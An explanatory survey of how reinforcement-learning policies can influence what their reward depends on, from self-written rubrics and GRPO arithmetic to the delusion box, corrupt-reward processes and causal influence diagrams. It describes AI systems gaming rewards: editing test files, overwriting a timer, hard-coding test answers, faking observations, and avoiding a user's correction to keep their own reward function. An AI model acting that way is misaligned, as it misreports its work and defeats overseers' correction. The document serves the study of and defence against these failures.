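# Policies that influence the inputs their reward is conditioned on

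## How a reward can depend on context that the policy influences

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, a grading procedure gives the attempt a numerical score called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-reward attempts more likely. The reward often depends on more than the attempt itself, such as a list of criteria, a reference answer, test files, a log of events or somebody's opinion. Sometimes the system in training can alter these, and it may then earn reward by altering them instead of doing the task. Theorists have worked on versions of this problem since at least 2007, mostly for hypothetical machines. As of 2026, it is also an ordinary engineering concern, because developers train language models on open-ended tasks that have no answer key, and some let the model help write the criteria.

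*Think-with-Rubrics* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to follow complicated instructions, and openly bases half of the reward on criteria that the model writes itself. For each instruction, the model first writes a rubric, a list of criteria that a good response should meet, and then writes the response. A second language model, the judge, marks whether the response meets each criterion. The reward is a weighted sum, with 0.3 for satisfying a reference rubric from an existing dataset, 0.5 for satisfying the model's own rubric, and 0.2 for correct format.

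Yu and colleagues recognize that the model could write a few trivial criteria and then meet them. They guard against this with a format term that peaks when the rubric has ten criteria and falls to zero at five or fifteen. The term discourages very short rubrics, but ten trivial criteria would still earn the full format reward. The reference rubric still gives the model a reason to improve its response, but no term directly scores the quality of the criteria.

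### Two routes to the same number

The policy is the system being trained, a rule that maps what the system observes to what it does or writes. For a language model, the rule is a probability distribution over the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. The reward is R(x, y, c), where x is the task, y is the work the policy produces, and c is the reward context, meaning everything else the reward depends on. Recent work on rubrics uses nearly the same notation. In *EvoLM* (2026), a judge J returns a score J(q, r, a) between 0 and 1 for an answer a to a question q under a rubric r. Besides a rubric, c can be a log file or a rater's belief.

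If designers fix c in advance, the policy can raise its reward only through y. If the policy can influence c, two causal routes lead to reward:

- policy → work → reward
- policy → reward context → reward

A policy's influence over c can be harmless. Yu and colleagues want their model to read its own rubric while it writes, so that a good rubric leads to a better response and the reward rises because the response is better. The influence becomes a problem when a change in c raises the reward without improving the response.

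The standard training algorithms are blind to the difference. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the formula behind most of them, the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta}\left[ R(\tau) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \right]$$

Here θ is the policy's parameters, J(θ) is its expected reward, τ is a rollout, a_t is the action at step t (a token, for a language model), and s_t is the situation in which the policy chose that action. Moving the parameters along the gradient of the log-probability makes the action more likely. R(τ) sets how far to move, and a negative value reverses the direction.

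The probability of a rollout is the product of the probabilities of the policy's actions and the environment's responses. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they do not contain θ. Those terms include whatever process turned an action into an altered rubric or an overwritten file, so the alteration affects the gradient only through a higher R. The algorithm therefore needs no model of how the context changed, and a policy can learn to change the context without representing that it affects the reward.

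When a policy writes its own rubric, the log-probability of the whole rollout is the log-probability of the rubric given the task, plus the log-probability of the response given the task and the rubric. The update multiplies the gradient of this sum by a single number computed from the reward. A high reward therefore reinforces both the rubric and the response, whether it came from a good response or a lax rubric.

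### A worked example

Many of these systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The algorithm samples several rollouts of the same task and compares them with one another. From each reward it subtracts the group's mean, then divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

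This result, called the advantage, applies to every token of the rollout. Training makes those tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose a policy makes eight rollouts in which the work is of the same middling quality. Six do the task honestly and score 0.5. The other two alter their own reward context and score 1.0. The mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.217, so each honest rollout gets an advantage of about −0.58 and each of the others gets about +1.73. The update therefore makes altering the context more likely and honest attempts less likely. As *OR Else* (2026) notes, the advantage estimate depends on which convention for the standard deviation an implementation uses. Dividing by seven instead of eight when computing the variance gives about −0.54 and +1.62, with the same signs.

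When nothing else separates the rollouts, the size of the gain hardly affects the advantages. If the two altered rollouts had scored 0.51 instead of 1.0, the advantages would still be −0.58 and +1.73, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. (Implementations add a small constant, which makes a difference only when the scores are almost identical.) Training can therefore reinforce a tiny gain from altering the context as strongly as a large one. Real differences in the work weaken this effect without cancelling it. If one of the honest rollouts scores 0.7 and the altered ones score 1.0, the honest rollout is above the mean and training reinforces it, but it reinforces each altered rollout seven times as strongly.

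How often the behaviour occurs matters more. If none of the eight rollouts alters the context, the update cannot reinforce doing so, however large the potential gain. Once all eight alter it and score 1.0, every advantage is zero, so the update does nothing to reverse the behaviour. GRPO also clips the size of each update and penalises drift from a reference copy of the policy. Both slow the change, whether or not the policy earned its reward by altering the context.

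Small grading errors can have the same effect in real training groups, even when nobody has altered a rubric. *MetaRubric* (2026) deleted the passage that had earned a response credit on a criterion and found that the judge could still award the credit. Replaying recorded GRPO groups without such awards could turn a positive advantage into a negative one, so one wrongly granted criterion was enough to determine whether training encouraged or discouraged a response.

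### Exploiting a reward and tampering with it

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) distinguish the observed reward, which the policy receives, from the intended reward, which it would receive if the reward measured what the designers want. Reward hacking is getting high observed reward by any means without doing the intended task. Reward tampering is reward hacking done by influencing the process that produces the reward.

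Much reward hacking involves no tampering. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the usual rubric reward as the total weight of the criteria a response meets, divided by the total positive weight. Meeting some criteria can therefore make up for missing others, and a policy can exploit this without changing the rubric. For example, a rubric might have one critical criterion of weight 3 and five easy criteria of weight 1 each. A response that misses the critical criterion but meets all the easy ones scores 5/8, while a response that meets the critical criterion and one easy one scores 4/8.

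A policy can also exploit the biases of a fixed judge. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) kept the rubrics fixed but added 0.5 to the score whenever a response showed some irrelevant feature, such as self-praise, and trained a small model on the total. In six of eight settings the model learned to produce the feature, and the total reward kept rising while the score without the bonus stalled or fell.

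Everitt and colleagues distinguish two forms of tampering. Reward function tampering changes the rule that turns information into reward, or the feedback from which a system learns that rule. In their hypothetical example, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer works out how to install its own update, which keeps its reward at the maximum. Reward-input tampering corrupts the information the rule receives without changing the rule. For example, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to have arrived, and stops driving.

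A rubric is hard to classify as either an input or part of the rule. In R(x, y, c) it is an input that the judge reads, but like a rule, it determines which properties of the response count. Everitt and colleagues accept that the classification depends on which part of the world one regards as the reward function. Commenters on Turner's (2025) essay *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target* disagreed on the same question. A model told to minimise a function's running time had overwritten the timer so that it returned zero. One commenter thought this looked like hacking the reward itself, while another counted the timer as an input, like a camera. A self-written rubric is probably best treated as part of the rule, and a falsified log as corrupted input.

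Tampering also implies that the influence goes beyond what the designers allowed. Yu and colleagues' model is assigned to write a rubric, so writing one isn't tampering. It would be tampering if the model picked criteria because they were easy to meet, since the designers would then lose their reason for trusting the rubric.

Usage in the field is looser than this. Anthropic reserves "reward tampering" for a model that alters its own training process, and compares it to an employee who hacks the payroll system to add a zero to their salary. A survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, lists the term among synonyms and close relatives of reward hacking, and classifies rewriting tests and exploiting logs as "environment-level" exploitation. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides cases into flawed reward signals and insufficiently constrained environments,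 but acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy. The division is still useful because the two kinds of problem need different fixes. Better criteria don't help if the policy can overwrite them, and preventing the policy from editing a rubric doesn't correct the rubric's flaws.

### When the influence takes effect

With a self-written rubric, the policy shapes c and receives the resulting reward within a single rollout. The same is true of an agent that edits a test file before the tests run. In both cases the policy gradient acts directly on this influence, because the tokens that changed the context receive credit for the result.

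One response can also influence the rewards of others in its group when they share a rubric. In *EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a policy writes eight responses to a query and then, under a different prompt, reads them and writes four candidate sets of criteria. A frozen copy of the initial model discards invalid criteria, and a frozen grader applies the rest to all eight responses. Something unusual in one response can thus become a criterion on which the other seven lose points. This influence is limited to criteria that favour some responses over others, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean score and so cancels any increase shared equally by all eight. *EvoRubric* also rewards the criteria-writing role for criteria that are valid, separate the responses and agree with the other candidate sets, but not directly for high response scores.

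Over the course of training, the policy can influence the rewards used in later updates. Guan and colleagues store up to ten of the generated criteria per query and reuse them when the query appears again. *EvoLM* alternates between training the policy and training a rubric generator on pairs of the policy's outputs. The iterative version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* repeatedly retrains its reward model on fresh samples from the policy, mixed with 10% older data.

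Ordinary policy-gradient training reinforces a rollout for that rollout's own reward, so a benefit that arrives many updates later reinforces whatever the policy is doing by then, not the behavior that caused it. The reward can still drift without any planning by the policy, because the policy's behavior determines what the next reward model learns from. Wang, Tian and colleagues call this co-adaptation and argue that the policy and evaluator often end up with the same blind spots.

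### Incentive, learned behaviour and aim

According to Everitt and colleagues, a policy has an incentive to change its rubric when it can do so and the change would increase its observed reward. This is a property of the training set-up, so one can examine it before training, for instance with a causal influence diagram, a graph of what can affect what. The incentive is absent if no directed path runs from the policy's decision through the rubric to the reward, but the presence of such a path shows only that the incentive may exist.

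The claim that a policy has learned to change its rubric is about behaviour, so the evidence for it is in the rollouts. An incentive to change the rubric can exist for a whole training run without producing that behaviour if the policy never happens to try it. In the example of the eight rollouts, two had already changed the rubric at the start.

Showing that a policy changes its rubric in order to get reward is much harder than showing that it changes its rubric. A policy can act in ways that reliably earn reward without representing reward, since the gradient reinforces whatever preceded a high score. Turner argues that the hacking observed in language models up to 2025 consists almost entirely of unintended solutions to tasks, such as hard-coding the answers to unit tests, and that different motives can produce the same behaviour. On this view, even a written chain of reasoning that mentions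 reward is ambiguous about the motive.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a policy reward-seeking to the degree that it acts on what it believes its grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, such a policy is indistinguishable from one that simply does what its developers want. To try to tell the two apart, they change a model's beliefs by training two copies on documents that make opposite claims about the grader's preferences, then give both copies the same task. If the copies diverge in the direction the documents imply, the model's beliefs about the grader are influencing what it does. The test cannot show whether the model values the grader's approval for itself or as a means to something else.

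## Agents that rewrite their reward or fake their observations, 2007–2017

In the first formal work on this problem, theorists stipulated an agent's objective rather than modelling its training. The objective was usually a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible course of events. They then worked out what a perfect planner would do if it could alter its own program or sensors.

### Why an agent would keep its utility function

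*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003, revised 2006) describes a computer that can rewrite any part of its own software. Its initial program contains a proof searcher and axioms about the hardware, the environment, the utility function and the program itself. The machine rewrites its software only after proving that doing so now gives higher expected utility than leaving the program alone. It can also replace its utility function, but only if it can prove that the change is better according to the old one.

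*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, extended the point to almost any sufficiently powerful AI system. If a book-loving agent let somebody give it the goal of burning books, it would then work against what it now values, so it has a reason to guard its utility function. Omohundro allowed for three odd exceptions. An agent might value having a particular function stored inside it, delete unused parts of a function that takes up too much memory, or adopt a desire for retribution, even to its own detriment, to deter attackers.

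*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proves that an agent will not replace its program if it judges the change by its present utility function. At every step, the agent chooses an action and the program it will run next, and it uses that function to evaluate each pair. Suppose that switching to another program were strictly better than keeping the current one. Because the same function scores both futures, the new program would have to choose a better action and successor at some later step. This contradicts the premise that the current program already chooses the best pair at every step. The proof also assumes that the agent discounts the future at a constant rate, that it changes programs only for a strict gain, and that the environment can neither read nor write its program. The causal work of 2019–2021 develops the same idea as current-reward-function optimisation.

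None of this protects the utility function's inputs. The Gödel machine's utility is typically the expected sum of its future reward inputs. Schmidhuber noted that if endlessly repeating one pleasurable action earned the most reward, the machine might delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, and repeat the action. Omohundro's example is a chess robot whose utility is the number in an internal register that counts its wins. A small sub-program can increase that number without playing chess.

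Omohundro thought designers could keep agents from tampering with their reward or observations by defining utility in terms of what the designers want to happen in the world. His *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007) predicts that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility measurements from corruption. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four kinds of agent they examined.

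### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau's agents are variants of AIXI, an idealised agent devised by Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, gives more weight to simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer could run AIXI, but its failures don't come from a lack of intelligence.

A delusion box is any mechanism that lets an agent change its observations before they reach it. Each action consists of an ordinary action on the world and a program d for the box to run. If the world produces the observation o, the agent receives d(o). Initially, the box passes every observation through unchanged.

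A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of its observation, so it can program the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists, and r̄ the average reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), which assumes the agent would get the maximum reward at every step if there were no box. The agent therefore uses the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), which is 67% if r̄ is 0.5 and 91% if r̄ is 0.9.

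A goal-seeking agent gets utility 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves that utility. It therefore programs the box to display the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success. If faking success takes three steps and achieving it takes ten, faking is the better choice once the agent is more than about 0.8% sure that the box exists. A prediction-seeking agent gets utility from predicting its next observation, so it makes the box output something predictable.

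The knowledge-seeking agent is different because its utility increases as its history rules out more possible environments. The agent wrote the program that the box runs, so the box's output can't help the agent tell one box-containing environment from another. To learn more, the agent has to let observations from the world through. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), this holds if the box cannot produce random observations and the agent cannot already predict the world.

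Even here, Ring and Orseau claim only that an optimal knowledge-seeking agent that already knows the true environment "will not consistently use" the delusion box. They call their reasoning "arguments" because much of it falls short of full proof. The result also offers little help to a designer who wants an agent to do something other than learn.

In a second set-up, the environment can overwrite the agent's program. A reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box then gets full reward for as long as its program stays intact, so in the special case that Ring and Orseau analyse, its best behaviour is the same as that of an agent that aims only to survive. It can fake its reward without changing its other observations, so it can still watch for threats. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, which stops them from seeing the same threats.

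These arguments apply only to an agent that foresees what the box will do, chooses by expected utility, and has explored enough to be confident that the box exists. A policy trained by gradient updates may do none of this. It could still learn to use such a box, but only after finding it by chance during a rollout.

### Defining utility over histories or over a model

Dewey (2011) argued in *Learning What to Value* that a reinforcement-learning agent will alter its environment to obtain reward whether or not this achieves what its designers wanted. Dewey proposed replacing the reward signal with a utility function U. The resulting observation-utility agent applies U directly to its history h, the full record of its actions and observations.

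This does not automatically defeat the delusion box, since Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent also computes utility from what it observes. Dewey's histories contain actions as well, however, so U could give a low score to any history in which the agent turned on the box. Somebody would still have to write such a function. Dewey's further proposal was to let the agent learn which of many candidate functions is right:

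$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_h P(h \mid a) \sum_U P(U \mid h)\, U(h)$$

The agent considers each history that might follow action a, scores it under every candidate U, and weights each score by that candidate's probability given the history.

The agent can also influence the weights P(U | h). Suppose a person is equally likely to want either of two tasks, and the agent can earn 0.9 on the first and 0.4 on the second. If it asks a fair question and follows the answer, its expected reward is 0.65. If it asks a leading question that always produces the answer "the first", and its learning rule takes the answer at face value, its expected reward is 0.9. A rule that treated the rigged answer as uninformative would remove the incentive to ask the leading question. The agent would then do the first task with an even chance that it was the wrong one, so if the wrong task is worth nothing, its expected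 reward would be only 0.45. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) set out conditions under which agents have this problem and constructed an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

Hibbard went back to Omohundro's suggestion of defining utility by what happens in the world. An agent has no direct access to the world, so Hibbard computes utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model q of its environment from its actions and observations, and then computes utility from the states of that model:

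$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z)$$

Here z is a possible history of the model's internal states, including states the agent never observes. Hibbard compares this to judging how happy his dogs are when he can't see or hear them. He bases that judgment on his belief that they are resting in the kitchen.

In one of Hibbard's two worked examples, the agent can directly observe a variable that is either true or false, keeps its value for four time steps, and is then redrawn at random. The agent gets a utility of 1 whenever its previous action matches the variable's current value. If it watches the variable, it predicts three steps out of four correctly and guesses the fourth, for an average utility of 0.875. The agent can also overwrite its observation, but then it can no longer see the variable and averages 0.5, so it does not overwrite it. If utility had depended on matching the observation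 instead of the variable, the agent could have averaged 1 by overwriting the observation.

The agent protects its observations because it needs them to keep its estimates accurate. In a deterministic world, it loses this reason once it has learned a perfect model, and it becomes indifferent to further observation. Before the agent has learned its model, the designer must also describe what it should value and hope that the description matches something in the model. Hibbard presents the examples as a demonstration and gives no proof for any broad class of agents. On his page *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, he argues that an inaccurate model would cause simpler and more serious failures anyway, such as trying to dry one's hair with a pistol. Later causal analyses of belief-based rewards examine more closely how an agent's actions affect those beliefs.

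### Corrupt-reward decision processes

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) replaced the box with a function attached to each state of the world, which turns an inner reward into the reward the agent sees. It considers a single action. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) extended the idea to many steps and to unintended errors. In one of its examples, an agent trained on a boat-racing game circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points, and lost every race.

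Their starting point is the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves between states and the next state depends only on the current state and action. A corrupt-reward process consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a set of possible rewards between 0 and 1, transition probabilities T, a true reward function Ṙ and a corruption function C. In state s the agent sees the observed reward:

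$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s))$$

A state is not corrupt if C leaves its reward unchanged. If a household robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and always reports 1, C maps every true reward in that state to 1.

Regret is the true reward a policy π loses by not knowing which world μ it is in. It compares π with the best policy for that world over t steps:

$$\text{Reg}(\mu, \pi, t) = \max_{\pi'} \left[ \dot G_t(\mu, \pi') - \dot G_t(\mu, \pi) \right]$$

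Here Ġ is expected total true reward. A policy's worst-case regret is its largest regret in any world the agent might be in.

Suppose the robot can either bake or stand in the shower, and observes a reward of 0.2 for baking and 1 for showering. These observations fit both a world where its sensor works and a world where the sensor reports one minus the true reward.

| State | Observed reward | True reward, world 1 | True reward, world 2 |
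|---|---|---|---|
| Baking | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Shower | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

If the robot always showers, it loses nothing in world 1 and 0.8 per step in world 2. If it always bakes, the losses are reversed. If it spends half its time on each, it loses 0.4 per step in both worlds. However it divides its time, the two losses add up to 0.8, so it loses at least 0.4 per step in one of the worlds. More exploration doesn't help, because the robot's observations are the same in both worlds.

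The no-free-lunch theorem generalises this example. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof compares two worlds. The first is the one with the largest gap in true reward between the best and worst policies. The second replaces each true reward x with 1 − x and adjusts the corruption function so that the observed rewards stay the same. Any policy behaves identically in both worlds, and its true rewards in them add up to 1 per step. Its regrets in the two worlds therefore add up to the gap, so the larger regret is at least half of it.

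The theorem holds whatever the agent is trying to maximise, even if that is the true reward. But it is a worst-case result. A designer with good reason to think that world 2 is very unlikely can build the agent to ignore that world, as long as the reason doesn't come from the observed reward.

### Choosing at random among good-enough states

Everitt and colleagues next assume that at most q states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high rewards are plentiful. Even then, an agent that maximises observed reward can do almost as badly as possible, and so can one that tries to maximise true reward and uses observed reward only as evidence. After exploring, the second agent settles in whichever state looks best given its prior beliefs. But the same observations could come from a world where that state has the lowest true reward and another has the highest.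 With 100 states at risk and only two corrupt, either agent can lose 0.99 per step. One solution is decoupled feedback, which lets the agent learn about one state while in another.

Quantilisation requires no extra feedback. The agent explores every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. Suppose that at least a fraction 1 − δ of the states meet this threshold. At most q of these are corrupt and might be worth nothing, while the others are truly worth at least δ. The agent's expected true reward per step is therefore at least

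$$\delta\left(1 - \frac{q}{(1-\delta)|S|}\right)$$

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(q/|S|), which limits the average regret to 1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))². With one corrupt state in 1,000, the threshold is about 0.97 and about 32 states meet it. The agent has roughly a 3% chance of picking the corrupt one, and its regret is at most about 0.06 per step.

Randomising helps because the corrupt state may be the one a maximiser would choose. But the agent has to randomise over states rather than actions. If one action leads to a good state and many lead to the corrupt one, an agent that randomises over actions will still usually end up in the corrupt state.

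Everitt and colleagues tested this on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was truly worth 0, one to four goal tiles were worth 0.9, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. With four goal tiles, Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action, averaged an observed reward of 0.92 and a true reward of 0.009. A quantilising agent with δ = 0.8, the threshold the formula gives, averaged the same observed reward but a true reward of 0.77. With one goal tile, its true reward was only 0.05 at that threshold and 0.38 at a threshold of 0.2. The formula's guarantee doesn't apply to this grid because it assumes that high rewards are plentiful, and here they aren't.

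The model also assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in, that there are finitely many states, and that a given state always corrupts reward in the same way. Everitt and colleagues leave open the case of an agent that builds a delusion box around itself. If the box's setting is made part of the state, every ordinary state has a copy in which the box is on, so at least half of all states may be corrupt. At exactly half, the regret bound rises to 0.91 per step, which is hardly any protection.

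## Causal influence diagrams and tampering with the reward function, 2019–2021

A corrupt-reward process specifies how much the observed reward differs from the true reward in each state, but not how the agent's actions caused the difference. Starting in 2019, Everitt and several groups of co-authors represented those causes as a graph. A designer can use the graph to check whether any path leads from the agent's decisions, through the reward function, to the reward.

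### Reading a causal influence diagram

Influence diagrams come from decision analysis, where people use them to decide what to do. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) instead use them to predict what a system trained to maximise an objective will do.

A causal influence diagram has three kinds of node. Square decision nodes represent the agent's choices, diamond-shaped utility nodes represent the quantities whose expected sum the agent maximises, and round chance nodes represent all other variables. A solid arrow means that one variable can directly affect another. A dotted arrow from a variable to a decision, called an information link, means that the agent observes the variable before it chooses. The arrows cannot form a loop.

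The diagram specifies only which variables can affect which. To complete the model, the designer gives each chance or utility node a probability distribution that depends on the nodes with arrows into it. The agent chooses a policy for each decision, which can depend only on the variables with information links into that decision.

In one of the examples in *Agent Incentives*, a system chooses posts to show to a user and gets utility from clicks. Seeing the posts may change the user's opinions, so two routes lead from the decision to the clicks:

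- posts → clicks
- posts → influenced opinions → clicks

The designers want the system to show posts that suit the user's interests, not to polarise the user so that their clicks become easier to predict.

An instrumental control incentive is an incentive to influence a variable X because doing so can raise utility. To define it, let U be total utility and X_d the value X would take if the agent chose d. Then U with the subscript X_d is the utility that results when X takes that value but everything else follows from the agent's actual decision. The agent has the incentive if, for every optimal policy π*, some d gives

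$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \text{pa}] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \text{pa}]$$

where pa is what the agent observes. If X is the user's opinions, the left-hand side is the expected number of clicks on the posts actually shown, from a user whose opinions a different set of posts had shaped.

Nobody has to calculate this to apply the main theorem. A diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path

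$$\text{decision} \rightarrow \dots \rightarrow X \rightarrow \dots \rightarrow \text{utility}$$

"Admits" means that at least one choice of probability distributions produces the incentive. Half of the proof shows that the incentive requires a path from the decision through X to utility. If no path leads from the decision to X, the decision does not affect X. If no path leads from X to utility, changing X does not affect utility. The two expectations are equal in both cases. For the other half, Everitt, Carey and their co-authors take an arbitrary diagram with a path from the decision through X to utility and construct distributions that make the expectations differ.

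The influenced opinions lie on such a path, but the user's original opinions do not, because the system cannot change them. An earlier version of the theory, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), would have counted the original opinions too, because its definition required only that the agent would gain from being able to set a variable. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) replaced that definition because it covered events the agent cannot bring about.

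The criterion also suggests basing the system's utility on clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences. Then no path from the system's choice of posts to its utility runs through the user's influenced opinions, but the system still has an incentive to choose posts the user would like. For this to work, the model has to predict what the user would click if earlier posts had not influenced them. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applies the same criterion to agents trained only on their immediate reward.

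An incentive can exist only if the diagram contains the corresponding path, but the path does not guarantee one, because a variable's actual distribution may not depend on every variable with an arrow into it. For instance, an agent whose reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state has nothing to gain by altering that function, even if the diagram contains the path. The diagram also does not show how strong an incentive is.

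Even the negative conclusion depends on the diagram being correct, since a designer who overlooks an arrow can rule out an incentive that exists. *Agent Incentives* acknowledges that the causal structure must be known, and adds that it often follows from how the designers built the agent and its objective. But designers are more likely to know a program's inputs this way than its effects on a user.

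### A reward function the agent can reach

In their 2021 paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues apply this analysis to a small gridworld. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them, and the user wants diamonds in a goal area. The reward at time t is

$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond},t} \cdot (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock},t} \cdot (\text{rocks in goal area})$$

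The two reward parameters Θ are tiles on the grid. Whenever the agent stands on one, that parameter's value switches between −1 and +1. The grid also has a user tile, and when the agent visits it, the user sets the parameters to their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The parameters are wrong at the start, so the agent gets reward for rocks instead of diamonds.

With at most one rock and one diamond in the goal area, the reward per step is as follows.

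| Parameters | Rock only | Diamond only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial: rock +1, diamond −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Intended: rock −1, diamond +1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Altered: both +1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

An optimal standard agent, which maximises the reward it will actually receive, sets both parameters to +1 and gathers everything. With one object of each kind, its observed reward is 2 per step, while its intended reward is 0.

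In the causal influence diagram, an action can affect the reward through the state of the grid, as the user intends, or through the reward function's parameters. Because of this second path, the agent may have an incentive to influence the parameters. In this grid it does, because it can reach the tiles and get more reward by changing them.

But the user's correction also affects the reward function through the same path, via the parameters. The agent changes its own reward function when it steps on the user tile, as it does when it steps on a parameter tile. To distinguish correction from tampering, Everitt and colleagues require a statement of the conditions under which the designers expect the implemented reward function to end up matching the intended one. In this example, the conditions are that the agent doesn't walk around the user and doesn't visit the parameter tiles. Tampering means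 influencing the reward function by making one of these conditions fail.

Tampering cannot be defined without such conditions. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the parameter tiles would be features of the world like any others, and stepping on one before collecting rocks would be a good plan. Under the definition, an agent that takes a detour to avoid correction also tampers with its reward function, even though it doesn't overwrite it.

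### Judging the future by the present reward function

Designers could try to isolate or encrypt the reward function, but Everitt and colleagues expect a sufficiently capable agent to find ways around most defences. They would rather remove the incentive. Their main method is current-reward-function optimisation, which they trace to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) had already drawn it as a diagram. At time k, a standard agent maximises the expected value of the sum on the left, while a current-reward-function agent maximises that of the sum on the right:

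$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_t) \qquad\qquad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_k)$$

The agent predicts the states S_t that a policy would lead to and scores them all with the current reward function. Its next action comes too late to change the function used for this scoring. In the gridworld, the initial function gives 0 to a goal area with one rock and one diamond, regardless of what the parameter tiles later show, so the agent gains nothing by switching the diamond tile to +1.

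To do this, the agent must be able to query the reward function about states that haven't occurred, because a stream of rewards isn't enough. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter point out in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* that most reinforcement-learning algorithms learn from the reward they receive at each step and therefore have an incentive to tamper.

If the reward function changes, the agent will pursue something different at the next step. It might push rocks into the goal area for a while and later remove them to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call this time-inconsistency and treat the agent at each step as a separate decision-maker with its own objective. How the agent behaves depends on whether it plans for its future selves.

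Suppose it does. The agent works backwards from the last step, calculating what each later self would do under every reward function that self might have, and then chooses its present action. The diagram now contains the path

$$A_1 \rightarrow \Theta_2 \rightarrow A_2 \rightarrow S_3 \rightarrow R_3$$

where R₃ is the reward according to the function at time 1. By keeping the reward function as it is, the agent makes its next self work for its present objective. This is Omohundro's argument for why an agent would guard its utility function. In the gridworld, the agent avoids both the parameter tiles and the user, and gathers rocks. It never sets the parameters to its own advantage, but avoiding the user breaks one of the intended conditions, so it still counts as tampering.

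Other agents, which Everitt and colleagues call TI-ignoring because they ignore time-inconsistency, plan as if they will control all future actions and keep using the present reward function. No path in such an agent's diagram leads from its action through a future reward function to its reward, so it has no incentive to change or protect the function. In the gridworld, the user stands directly below the agent's starting position and a wall blocks the way to the right. A TI-ignoring agent has no reason to take a detour, so it walks over the user, receives the correction and gathers diamonds.

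This good result depends on the layout, because the agent has no reason to avoid the user or to seek the user out. It also does nothing to prevent accidents that would damage its reward function. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on whether protection from accidents matters more than letting the user make changes.

The learning algorithm may determine this choice. Q-learning values an action by assuming that the best-known actions will follow it, whereas the related algorithm Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes next. Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest that Q-learning may naturally ignore changes to its future behaviour, and that some variants of Sarsa may take them into account. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) shows that one generalisation of Sarsa behaves the same way as Q-learning, so the distinction isn't reliable for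 whole families of algorithms.

### Trying it out

Everitt, Kumar and Hutter ran an experiment in an earlier version of the gridworld, in which the agent could change the reward function by pushing a word. The user wanted diamonds, but there were more rocks. A standard agent soon learned to push the word and collect rocks. It earned more observed reward than a current-reward-function agent but did much worse at collecting diamonds.

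The current-reward-function agent learned one value function for rocks and another for diamonds, and maximised whichever the current reward function specified. If it accidentally pushed the word that changed the reward function, it would switch to rocks. The experiment confirms the theory in a case built to fit it, where the designers could list in advance everything the reward might depend on.

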